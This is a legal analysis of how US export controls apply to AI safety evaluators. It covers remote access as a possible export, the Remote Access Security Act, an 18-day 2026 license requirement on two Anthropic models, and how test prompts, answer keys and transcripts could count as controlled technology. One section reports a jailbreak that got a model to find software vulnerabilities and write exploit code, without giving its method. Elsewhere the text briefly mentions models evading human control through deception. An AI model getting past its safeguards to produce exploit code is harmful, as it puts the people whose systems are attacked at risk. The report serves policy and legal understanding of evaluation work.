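**Inspecting activations.** Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while processing a prompt. They are a kind of output, and those from a single prompt would hardly help anyone build a model. But their layout can reveal how many layers the model has and how wide each one is, which is information about its design. An evaluator that collects activations from millions of prompts, with documentation explaining them, learns much more. Whether the information counts as "technology" depends on how much it would help someone develop or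 produce the model. Running the evaluator's analysis on the developer's own machines and returning only the results can reduce the risk.

If a foreign tester reads unpublished source code on a screen, the developer has released it to them, even if they can't save a copy and the server is in California. The cloud opinions don't change this. Whether the release needs a license depends on the code's classification and the tester's country.

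An evaluator may reach several kinds of material through the same login, so classifying each kind is safer than asking whether "access" as a whole is an export.

### Where the traditional answer weakens

BIS ended the 2009 opinion by warning that any deviation from the stated facts might lead to different obligations. A modern evaluation deviates from those facts in several ways. The developer knows who the testers are and what they are trying to do, and often works closely with them. The service also provides more than computing power, because a model can return expertise that the customer never had, whereas an ordinary program transforms information that the customer supplies.

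The opinions are also letters to individual requesters, not regulations, so BIS can change its interpretation without amending the EAR. A developer that relied on them in good faith would have a strong argument against a penalty for past access, but much less protection if BIS sent a new letter telling it to stop providing access.

BIS's guidance on cloud computing doesn't cover military items. Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) noted that BIS was the only main US export agency that had issued formal guidance on the subject. An evaluator whose tests involve ITAR technical data can't assume that DDTC would reason the same way.

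### Is access a release of technology?

The opposing view is that what a user can do with the model matters more than where the weights are. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, explains that if a foreign national's access counts as a deemed export, then providing access to a capability becomes like providing controlled technical knowledge. Reddie describes the question as open to debate and does not say that the law supports this.

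The analogy makes intuitive sense. An American missile engineer who answers a foreign client's questions by phone is plainly exporting if the answers contain controlled technology, even without leaving the country or handing over documents. A capable model that answers the same questions could do the same damage. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) adds that a government can't "un-export" a capability once it has spread, which is a reason to act before there is proof of harm.

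Using a model over the internet is hard to fit into the legal definitions. Hoefer asks whether the export would be the weights, inference (running the model to produce an answer) or the capability itself. The weights may be "technology", but the user doesn't receive them. Inference is a service. A capability is not information, so it can't be "technology".

Technology also has to be necessary for some item. Mayer Brown points out that the Commerce Department's June letter did not identify the items that Anthropic's models were supposed to be necessary for. It adds that the EAR use the word "required" where the statute has "necessary". On the control list, "required" covers only the part of the technology that is peculiarly responsible for the controlled performance. A general-purpose model that can help with thousands of tasks is hard to describe that way. The EAR's definition of technology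 does mention "models", but Mayer Brown says that wording dates from 1996 or earlier, so it can't have been written with AI models in mind.

The "release" requirement is no easier to meet. A conversation with a model reveals its answers, but usually very little about how the developer built it. The law controls what the missile engineer says, not the engineer, so a call about gardening is not an export. The analogy therefore supports controlling particular answers much better than it supports requiring a license for every login.

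Distillation, in which someone trains a new model to imitate another model's answers, gives the government a somewhat better argument. A large enough collection of answers could arguably be information for developing a model. Hoefer mentions a single-source report that officials feared distillation in the Anthropic case, although Anthropic says nobody raised it. But most evaluators collect far fewer answers than distillation needs, and a contract can forbid using them for training.

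The argument that remote access is an export is strongest for a model without safeguards, because a login can resemble a password that unlocks controlled technology. If a developer gives a foreign team a login to test whether the model will explain how to make a controlled weapon component, both sides know that a release may follow, and the developer would struggle to claim that it had only provided a computing service. The same argument has almost no force for a test of whether a model flatters its users.

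### What the Remote Access Security Act would add

Congress has considered giving BIS explicit power over remote access. The *Remote Access Security Act*, as the House passed it in January 2026, would add remote access to the activities that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government regulate, alongside exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. Before anyone needed a license under the new power, BIS would have to write controls, and the Commerce Secretary would have to determine that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

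The House definition covers a foreign person who reaches an item through any network connection from somewhere other than the item's location. This would include a British tester in San Francisco who uses a model on a server in Virginia. The definition also includes negligent access but leaves the standard for criminal liability unchanged, so an evaluator that carelessly let a foreign colleague use a restricted login might face a civil penalty.

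Senators McCormick, Wyden, Cotton and Coons introduced a much narrower Senate version of the *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) in December 2025. It is mostly about foreign adversaries renting American chips.

| | House version | Senate version |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Any item under US export jurisdiction | Only items on the Commerce Control List |
| Users | Any foreign person, wherever they are | Governments, organizations and people of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea |
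| Form of access | Any network connection | Rented computing infrastructure, used from outside the United States |
| Required finding | Use of the item could pose a serious risk | Use of the item has demonstrated a serious risk |
| Duration | No end date | Ends 10 years after enactment |

A London nonprofit that sends prompts to a hosted model could come under the House version if BIS wrote a suitable rule. The Senate version would not cover it, because the nonprofit is not from one of the four countries and is not renting infrastructure. Model weights are no longer on the control list. The Senate bill's examples of serious risk include training models that conduct cyberattacks, evade human control through deception or make biological weapons easier to design. Many evaluators test for these dangers, but neither version contains an exception for safety testing.

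The bill had apparently not become law by early December 2026. The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, which tracks the bill, records a House vote of 369 to 22 and a referral to the Senate Banking Committee. Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act*, updated in June, still listed January 13 as the date of the last action. If the Senate does not act before this Congress ends in early January 2027, both versions will lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

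### Does the bill show that BIS lacks this power now?

Mayer Brown argues that the Remote Access Security Act supports the view that BIS cannot already regulate remote access, since Congress would otherwise have little reason to grant it that authority. The sponsors' press release, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, 2025), similarly states that the 2018 act "does not explicitly address remote access". In June 2026, two weeks after the Anthropic letter, two House members introduced another bill, the Cloud Security Act. They argued that existing controls restrict the sale of advanced chips but do not adequately address renting them through the cloud, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

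The government can reasonably reply that a pending bill doesn't settle what existing law permits. Legislators often propose bills to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have, and "not explicitly" leaves room for an implied power. The views of one chamber in 2026 are also poor evidence of what Congress meant in 2018. In a 1990 pension case, the Supreme Court called proposals that never became law "a particularly dangerous ground" for interpreting an earlier statute. The sponsors were also mainly worried about chips. A customer who rents a chip may learn nothing from it, so a gap in the law for chips would not prove there is one for a model that passes on technical knowledge.

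BIS's conduct is better evidence than the bill. For years it has restricted remote use by attaching conditions to exported hardware, without calling the use an export. One example, discussed in the 2009 opinion, is a license exception for computers that barred nationals of five countries from using the machines, even remotely. A January 2026 chip rule in the Federal Register requires Chinese buyers to screen remote users and keep out unauthorized ones. This practice fits the traditional reading better than the June letter does. It doesn't prove that BIS lacks a more direct power, since an agency may choose one method without giving up another.

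BIS took the same approach in a November 2026 rule, which it said was meant to stop people from getting around chip restrictions through data centers in third countries (BIS, 2026). The rule puts the license requirement on the chips, and Wiley's lawyers conclude that it narrows the traditional position but doesn't entirely overturn it. According to Morrison Foerster, the data center control applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed, or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. A London evaluator with no parent company in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country can still rent a few dozen chips in Malaysia without coming under that control.

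## What happened when the United States required a license for two Anthropic models?

For 18 days in June 2026, Anthropic needed a Commerce Department license to give any foreign person access to its two newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department exempted some organizations from the Mythos 5 requirement on June 26 and lifted the requirement for both models on June 30. A customer sued but dropped the case once the models were available again, so no court decided whether the department had the authority to impose the requirement.

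### The executive order and the release

On June 2, President Trump issued an executive order on advanced AI and security. According to S&P Global (2026), it tells federal agencies to set up a voluntary framework. Under it, developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would get it early. The order explicitly avoids licensing. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) credits this to David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI and feared that a licensing regime would entrench the biggest companies.

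Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on June 9, before the agencies had built the framework. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look dangerous. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few members of Project Glasswing, its program for organizations that use the models to defend software against attack. Anyone who got completely past Fable 5's safeguards would therefore have had something close to Mythos 5.

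Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organizations tried to break the safeguards before launch. Together with Anthropic's own teams, they spent thousands of hours on this, according to the statement. None had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities at once.

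### The reported jailbreak and the security case

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a narrower jailbreak, and the government learned of it. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers' prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

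Officials considered this serious. One told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down until national security agencies had hardened their own systems, which might take a few weeks. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays Sacks's account that Anthropic refused to either fix the flaw or pull the model, and that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic did not address the alleged refusal in its statements of June 12 and June 30.

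Anthropic disputed the danger. It tried the tasks from the Amazon report on other models, and Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which is far less capable.

If the Amazon report was all the government had, these results badly weaken the case for restricting Fable 5 but not its rivals. But the security case is broader than one report. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. A partial bypass is some evidence that a fuller one exists, and if the government waits for proof, an attacker may find the fuller one first. The government could reasonably want a few weeks to patch important systems first.

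Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He named CAISI as the office that makes such assessments. S&P Global's account of the hearing includes no findings from this evaluation. The only CAISI conclusion made public comes from Anthropic, which reports that CAISI researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the episode and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That conclusion fits poorly with the government's account, although the remaining risk could be unacceptable even with good safeguards.

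### The June 12 letter and the shutdown

Anthropic received the letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. It was an is-informed letter, which BIS uses to tell one company that specified exports now need a license. The department kept it private, but Bloomberg obtained a copy. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's story, quotes the main sentence. Anthropic had to get an individual license before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement also covered deemed exports and would last until further notice. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for ignoring it.

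The letter used the term "foreign person", but Anthropic's statement, and most of the press after it, said "foreign national". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* traces the letter's term to section 772.1 of the EAR, which defines it to exclude permanent residents. A Brazilian tester with a green card is a foreign national in ordinary speech but not a foreign person, so Anthropic needed no license to give that tester access in San Francisco. An evaluator that relied on Anthropic's wording would have excluded permanent residents for no legal reason.

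The letter was broader than Anthropic's summary in other respects. "Foreign person" includes organizations formed under foreign law, and "any destination worldwide" covers an American citizen working in London, who is neither a foreign person nor a foreign national.

*U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, from Cyber Security News, goes through the letter by section number, and the section on "in-country transfer" covers items that change hands within a single foreign country. Axios called this "domestic transfer", which could mislead readers into thinking that Anthropic needed a license to serve Americans at home. Nothing in the quoted text stopped Anthropic from giving Fable 5 to a US citizen in the United States.

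Anthropic cut off that citizen as well, because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) reports that a script sending Fable 5 a short message about once a minute got its first error at 9:59 p.m. Eastern time, a little over four and a half hours after the letter arrived. Anthropic's other models stayed available. Reddie remarks that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. That's possible, but no company could have sorted hundreds of millions of users by immigration status in one evening.

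### The partial exemption and the end of the controls

On June 26, Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes at length. Anthropic no longer needed a license to provide Mythos 5 to the organizations listed in the attached Annex A or to "their foreign national employees". Anthropic's own foreign employees could also use the model again. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

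Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, while Fable 5 stayed under export control. This order makes some sense because the government could vet every organization that received Mythos 5, whereas Fable 5's safety depended on safeguards that officials had just seen someone bypass.

The third letter, dated June 30, withdrew the license requirement for both models. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) lists the commitments Lutnick cited as the reason. Anthropic would look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on release protocols for current and future models. Commerce could bring back the requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed.

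Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on July 1 with a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often. Mythos 5 returned more slowly. After the license requirement ended, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on access for the rest of its American and international Glasswing partners. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile and said it undercut global safety and governance at a pivotal time.

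### The two legal grounds

Lutnick cited two provisions, and each of them supports only part of what the letter did.

Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a license where an item might be diverted to military intelligence use in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick wrote that officials feared this kind of use, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald.

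According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has sent is-informed letters fairly regularly to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about specific customers in China. Lawyers had not seen one that covered the whole world. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person regardless of country or purpose. The letter applied a provision written with Chinese and Russian intelligence services in mind to people such as a Canadian programmer at a legal software company.

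The best argument for the government's position is the risk of diversion. A Russian intelligence officer can open an account from Norway under a false name, so a license requirement for Russia alone would accomplish little. This is a good argument when a product has hundreds of millions of users whom the company barely knows. It is much weaker for an evaluator with a contract, a known address and a list of named staff, but the June 12 letter made no distinction between such evaluators and other users.

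**Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act**, the statute behind the EAR, lets the department put interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The Act mentions notifying a single company as one way to impose such a control. This provision is not tied to military intelligence or to particular countries, so it fits a worldwide requirement better.

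The license requirement's weakness is procedural. In a June 18 letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick whether the department had gone through the interagency and public notice process that, in their reading, must come before it identifies an emerging technology. Kessler said in July that there had been no interagency review and none was necessary, because is-informed letters don't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. That answer is reasonable for section 744.22(b) but less convincing for section 4817, because the members had asked about identifying the technology.

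The provision that allowed the department to act overnight concerns particular countries, and the one that could apply worldwide may require steps that the department skipped. A court might still have accepted the two provisions together. Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" before the letter became public. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless makes the government's case more broadly, arguing that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern.

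Both provisions also assume an export, and remote use has not traditionally counted as one. Harvard Law Review makes two points against counting it. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that merely potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal anything. The deemed export rule also excludes object code, even though a patient engineer can partly reconstruct source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distilling a model shouldn't make logging in to it a release.

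The same essay considers whether sanctions law would have served the government better. The Treasury already restricts some cloud services to Russia, which is closer to what Lutnick wanted. But most sanctions depend on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which bars controls on "informational materials", and a model's answers could well qualify.

### What the letters meant for an evaluator

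The table shows how the quoted text of the letters applies to different evaluators. Its answers depend on the department's assumption that giving someone access to a model is an export.

| Evaluator | Did Anthropic need a license from June 12? | And for Mythos 5 from June 26? |
|---|---|---|
| American, on the annex, with foreign staff | Yes, for the foreign staff | No |
| American, off the annex, all US persons working in the United States | No | No |
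| American, off the annex, with foreign staff | Yes, for the foreign staff | Yes, for the foreign staff |
| Abroad, off the annex | Yes | Yes |

For Fable 5, the answers in the middle column held until June 30.

Anthropic described the approved organizations on the annex as American organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, which doesn't sound like a description of evaluators. An evaluator on the annex would have had fairly secure access for its employees of any nationality, but only until Lutnick edited the list. The exemption, as Axios quotes it, mentions employees but not contractors. Many evaluators bring in outside specialists for a single test, and it would have been unwise to assume that the exemption covered a Canadian virologist on a two-week contract.

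An all-American team not listed in the annex never needed a license under the text of either letter. It still had no access, because Anthropic had switched Mythos 5 off for everyone and then restored it only to the organizations the government had approved. Axios wrote that export controls remained for every organization not on the list, which fairly describes who could use the model but overstates what the law required. An evaluator in this position could have asked Anthropic for access and pointed out that no license was necessary. Anthropic could have agreed, or declined because it didn't want to annoy the department in the middle of a negotiation.

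If Anthropic had restored access to unlisted organizations, a team with some foreign staff could have continued its work using only its US persons, as long as nobody else could reach the model. Keeping others out takes more than withholding a password. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* warns about indirect use, where internal tools or automated agents pass requests on to a controlled model. Evaluators run most of their tests through shared software of this kind, so a foreign engineer who started a batch of tests from a dashboard might have used Mythos 5 without logging in to it.

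Foreign testers employed by an outside evaluator would not have been exempt even if they worked in Anthropic's offices, because the June 26 exemption covered only Anthropic's own foreign employees. The original letter had also caused trouble inside Anthropic. Rozenshtein pointed out that a control on the weights would mainly affect the company's foreign employees, perhaps including some of the researchers it needed to fix the jailbreak.

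An evaluator in London could get access only if Anthropic obtained a license for it. Under the letter, Anthropic had to apply through BIS's online portal and mention the letter in the application. The evaluator could supply information about its staff, ownership and security, but only Anthropic could decide whether to apply. Anthropic was trying to get the whole requirement lifted within weeks, so it had little reason to spend time on individual applications. Hiring more Americans in London wouldn't have helped, because the license requirement covered "any destination worldwide".

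### Which testers lost access

The UK AI Security Institute is the clearest case of an evaluator that lost access. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the institute was evaluating the models when the directive cut it off. This is a single press report, but it is consistent with Anthropic's statement that the institute had tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch. The end of the controls did not guarantee access to later models. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that Anthropic refused the institute access to that model in September.

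The other reports concern the US National Security Agency (NSA). In Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), two people familiar with the matter said parts of the agency had lost access to Mythos 5. One said some analysts received notice on a Friday, and the other said the NSA might still be able to use earlier versions under previous arrangements. The Economist's defense editor, citing a US official, wrote that the agency's red teams, which attack their own side's systems to find weaknesses, had lost access because their authority to use Mythos came through Project Glasswing.

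These teams were using Mythos to test government networks, not to evaluate the model. Their case is still informative because the NSA is part of the US government and so is not a "foreign person" under any reading of the term. It lost access because of how Anthropic and the government carried out the restriction, not because the letter required a license for it.

CAISI evidently had some access while the controls were in force. Anthropic built its new classifier after June 12, and CAISI's researchers had tested it by June 30. Anthropic did not name the private organizations that took part in the pre-launch testing or say whether any were still working when it shut the models down.

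### The lawsuit

On June 23, a San Jose company called Legion LegalTech sued the government in federal court in Washington. Legion makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and had built its platform on Anthropic's models. The company is American, but some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. It asked the court to vacate the directive and said it would seek a preliminary order to stop enforcement in the meantime. Anthropic was not a party to the suit.

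Legion's main claim, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), was that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and the sanctions statute. Legion also argued, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, that no existing export classification covers access to a model in the cloud. Legion was right about the classifications, since even the unenforced ECCN 4E091 covered only weights. But the purpose of an is-informed letter is to require a license where the control list does not, so the missing classification mattered less than whether access is an export. The complaint also raised the argument about informational materials.

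Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, so the court never decided the case. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, quotes one of the firm's lawyers as saying that the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

An evaluator that loses access to a model in the same way could try a similar suit, since Legion sued as a customer with a contract, not as the company that received the letter. The suit would be hard to win because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's decisions from most of the ordinary rules for challenging federal agencies. A plaintiff has to show that the department acted outside its powers, not just that it acted hastily or on thin evidence. The suit would probably also be too slow, since a pre-release test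 may last only a few days and the court had not ruled when Fable 5 became available again, eight days after Legion filed.

### OpenAI's limited release and the 0Y521 proposal

On the day of the partial exemption, OpenAI held back GPT-5.6, though the published accounts mention no license requirement for it. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had asked OpenAI to limit the model to vetted partners. Mayer Brown quotes OpenAI's announcement without naming the company. OpenAI had previewed the model's capabilities to the government, was starting with a "small group of trusted partners", and had told officials who they were. It called the limited release a "short-term step" until the framework under the June 2 order was ready. According to Axios, OpenAI did not consider the government reviews sustainable.

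A request does not change the law, so OpenAI could still have given GPT-5.6 to an evaluator in London without a license, assuming that none of the usual restrictions on parties and purposes applied. For an evaluator outside the partner group, though, the practical effect is much like a ban, with no letter to challenge and no license to apply for. It is also debatable how voluntary such a request now is. Kessler told the House committee that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict models whose developers don't follow the path in the executive order, and that companies now know this.

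Mayer Brown's alternative to private letters is a published control in the temporary category ECCN 0Y521. The Y stands for the type of item, so software is listed under 0D521 and technology under 0E521. A listing lasts one year, and BIS can extend it for up to two more. In January 2020, BIS used the category for AI software that trains neural networks to analyze satellite images, and required a license to export it to any country except Canada.

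A London nonprofit could read the entry, ask a developer whether a model met the description, and apply for access months before a test. Competing developers with similar models would face the same rule, which would address one of the complaints about the Anthropic letter.

The nonprofit might still be worse off than it was in June. A listing could last for years, whereas the Anthropic controls lasted 18 days. If BIS followed the 2020 example, British and Australian testers would need licenses just as Chinese ones would. Unless BIS made an exception for safety testing, most foreign evaluators would routinely have to apply for permission. Listing a model would also leave open whether logging in to it is an export. Kessler told the committee that he expected more rules on the release of frontier models but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

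## Can test prompts, model answers and reports be controlled?

A prompt, a model's answer or a draft report can need a license, because export law applies to what a text contains, no matter who or what wrote it. Most tests never produce text that needs one. The main exceptions are tests of whether a model could help someone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or break into computers, because those tests are designed to draw out information that the control lists describe. They also depend on scarce specialists. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, point out that many of the world's top biosecurity experts are foreign nationals.

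### Why authorship doesn't matter

The ITAR define technical data as information required for activities such as the design, production, operation or repair of a defense article. eCFR's *§ 120.33 Technical data* lists blueprints, plans and instructions as examples and sets no condition on who or what produces them. The EAR's definition of technology doesn't mention authors either. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* concludes that both regimes clearly cover model-generated text. It also argues that a detailed schematic of a missile guidance system is as dangerous in a chat window as in a leaked document.

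Treating individual model answers as controlled "technology" is a much stronger legal position than treating access to a model as an export, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026. Harvard Law Review discusses Alan Rozenshtein's version of this theory, under which an answer might be "technology" if it is necessary for developing a regulated item. The theory covers only answers that meet the definition, so the government could hardly use it to restrict a whole model.

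Much of what a model writes isn't technical data under the ITAR. The definition excludes general scientific principles commonly taught in schools and universities, as well as general descriptions of defense articles. An answer that contains only this kind of information isn't technical data, even if the question was alarming.

The strictest rule applies to nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about their design and manufacture is "Restricted Data" unless the government has declassified it, and the government has long held that this category includes information private people work out for themselves. An evaluator whose test produced such material might be holding classified information, which is a good reason to plan tests of a model's nuclear weapons knowledge with the Energy Department from the start.

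### The Law Reform Institute's tests

The Law Reform Institute, a legal policy group, tested whether publicly available models already produce ITAR-controlled information. It worked with an expert who used to do commodity jurisdiction analyses for DDTC to determine whether the ITAR covered particular items. The testers asked models from four leading US developers straightforward questions about several categories of the US Munitions List. Every model produced information that would probably count as technical data in at least one category.

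The institute, which reported the results through Just Security, has not named the categories because it doesn't want to give anyone a guide to getting around the rules. That is sensible, but it means outsiders can't check the result.

The institute describes the tests as a proof of concept. They don't show how often models produce controlled information, or how much of it. Nobody checked the answers by building anything. Their accuracy matters legally as well as for safety, because wrong instructions are unlikely to count as "required" for making a weapon. An expert's opinion that something would probably qualify is also not a ruling by DDTC.

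In other respects the tests probably understate the problem. The testers used no jailbreaks, but evaluators routinely use them and often work with model versions with fewer safeguards. The tests also predate the models of late 2026. An evaluator that runs a serious weapons test on a current model should assume some of the answers will be controlled.

### From the first question to the final report

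Information can pass between people many times during one test. In this hypothetical case, an American nonprofit with some foreign staff tests an unreleased model for a San Francisco developer to see whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

1. The developer briefs the evaluator on its own earlier results. If the briefing describes a dangerous answer in detail, every foreign person in the room may receive controlled information.
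2. An American biologist writes the questions and an answer key. The questions may reveal little, but the key has to contain the right answers, so it is usually the more sensitive document. Showing either one to a Canadian reviewer may be a release.
3. An Indian engineer loads both files into the testing software. The engineer doesn't need to read them to do this, but may receive a release by opening them.
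4. The model answers. Anyone who reads the answers as they arrive receives them, including a foreign tester who typed the questions.
5. Graders compare the answers with the key. One of them works from Manchester, so the evaluator exports the transcripts to Britain by sending them there.
6. The team goes through the worst answers with the developer's engineers, who want to improve the safeguards. Some of the engineers are foreign persons too, and talking on the phone counts as much as sending a file.
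7. The evaluator writes a full report for the developer and a shorter one for the public. Until publication, each foreign person who reads a draft is another recipient.

Bloomfield and colleagues follow similar steps and conclude that a single round of testing might need several authorizations from different agencies. They include the work on safeguards, which is easy to overlook because it comes after the test.

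One conversation can involve two agencies because it can pass from one regime to the other. The EAR list many dangerous pathogens and toxins. The ITAR cover biological agents specifically developed or modified to cause more casualties, damage crops or degrade equipment, according to Rensselaer's *Biological, Hazardous, or Radioactive Materials*. A tester who begins with a listed pathogen and then asks about making it more harmful may move from EAR technology to ITAR technical data within a few messages.

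According to Just Security, deciding whether a piece of information is controlled typically takes an expert hours, so classifying thousands of transcripts one at a time is impractical. It is more practical to sort the questions before the test by the most sensitive answer each could produce, and then limit who sees the transcripts from each group.

### When the exclusions for public information fail

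Models learn largely from public text, and their answers are often public information too. The EAR do not control an answer that only repeats a published paper, because of the exclusion in eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*.

Just Security gives three reasons why the exclusion for public information doesn't cover every model answer. A model can combine scattered facts, or go beyond them, to produce information that no source contains. Some of its training data may not meet the legal tests for public information. And a reply to one user is not a publication, even if anyone can use the model.

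The last of these is clearly right. The argument about combining facts is convincing for a new design, but less so for a well-organized summary of public papers. Neither BIS nor DDTC has said how much a model has to add before the result counts as new.

Test questions raise the same issue. Evaluators usually keep their questions and answer keys secret so that future models can't train on them. If an expert compiled a key from published papers, the exclusion may cover most of it, but it won't cover what the expert added from experience and never published.

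The ITAR's counterpart, "public domain", is narrower. Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview* sets out the definitions together. The ITAR list includes bookstores, libraries, patents and open conferences in the United States, but not websites. Other forms of public release count only after the responsible government agency approves them. A detail from a public web page may therefore be free of the EAR but still count as technical data under the ITAR. The Energy Department's rules on nuclear technology have their own definitions, which also exempt technology prepared for publication from control.

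A separate exclusion for *fundamental research* may cover evaluators that publish their work. The ITAR limits it to accredited American universities. The EAR version, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, has no such limit, so a nonprofit or a company can use it if researchers in the field ordinarily publish such results and the team intends to publish its own. BIS accepts research as "intended for publication" even if no journal takes it.

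Many evaluations would still have trouble qualifying for the exclusion, because researchers lose it when they accept restrictions on publication. BIS lets a sponsor review a paper before publication, but only to protect patent rights or prevent disclosure of the sponsor's proprietary information. According to University of California guidance, the research no longer qualifies if the sponsor will also consider whether to withhold the results. In Transluce's agreement with OpenAI, redactions that protect OpenAI's trade secrets would probably be compatible with the exclusion, but the ban on publishing results about internal models would not be.

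The exclusion also covers only the research's results. A developer's confidential training document that was controlled before the test stays controlled even if the evaluator publishes everything it finds.

Once a team decides to withhold a finding, that finding becomes subject to the EAR if it is technology. Responsible evaluators withhold the most dangerous details, which are also the most likely to be on the control list, so the exclusion tends not to cover the findings for which they most need it. Publishing everything would avoid this problem but undermine the purpose of the test.

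### License routes under the EAR

Controlled technology doesn't always need a license. Until December 2023, technology for the listed pathogens and toxins needed one for every country, which was the biggest obstacle for biological tests. *Allied Governments Favorable Treatment* (2023), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), dropped this requirement for most of that technology when it is sent to countries in the Australia Group, whose 43 members coordinate their controls on chemical and biological items. In 2021, BIS approved about 1,000 applications to send these pathogens, toxins and related technology to member countries and denied none.

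A British, Canadian or Japanese tester can therefore receive most EAR-controlled biological technology without a license. The main exception is technology for producing or disposing of two toxins that also fall under the Chemical Weapons Convention. This technology needs a license for every country, even Canada. Some evaluators will want to test for these toxins, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that a tester from an allied country is always exempt.

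License Exception GOV may cover some recipients outside the group. Bloomfield and colleagues explain that it lets exporters send controlled technology to a foreign government agency or an international organization that is working with the United States or an ally on biodefense or counterproliferation. The recipient must use the technology for official, non-commercial purposes. A Singaporean government institute might qualify if its test were part of such a program, but a private evaluator working for a developer would not.

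Most other transfers to people from outside the Australia Group need an individual license. A first license can take a month or more, but developers often want to finish an evaluation within weeks. BIS can issue licenses that run for several years and allow repeated transfers to named recipients, so evaluators don't have to wait for a new license before every test.

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* notes that each deemed export application covers one foreign person and includes a resume, which officials check for the risk that the person will pass the technology on. The employer has to keep that person away from the controlled work until BIS decides. An evaluator would do best to apply when it hires someone rather than wait for a particular test, though this doesn't help with a specialist who joins for two weeks.

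### The narrower routes under the ITAR

Under the ITAR, a US person needs a license to disclose technical data to a foreign person in any form, including speech, unless an exemption applies. eCFR's *Licenses for the Export of Technical Data and Classified Defense Articles* names the license for unclassified data, a DSP-5, and notes that technical assistance generally requires a separate agreement. DDTC can also authorize several years of transfers to named people. Some of the exemptions could matter to evaluators:

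- The Defense Department can ask for the disclosure in an official written request or directive.
- A contract with a US government agency can provide for the export, but not if the data disclose details of a weapon's design, development or production. This rules out much of what a weapons test is meant to find.
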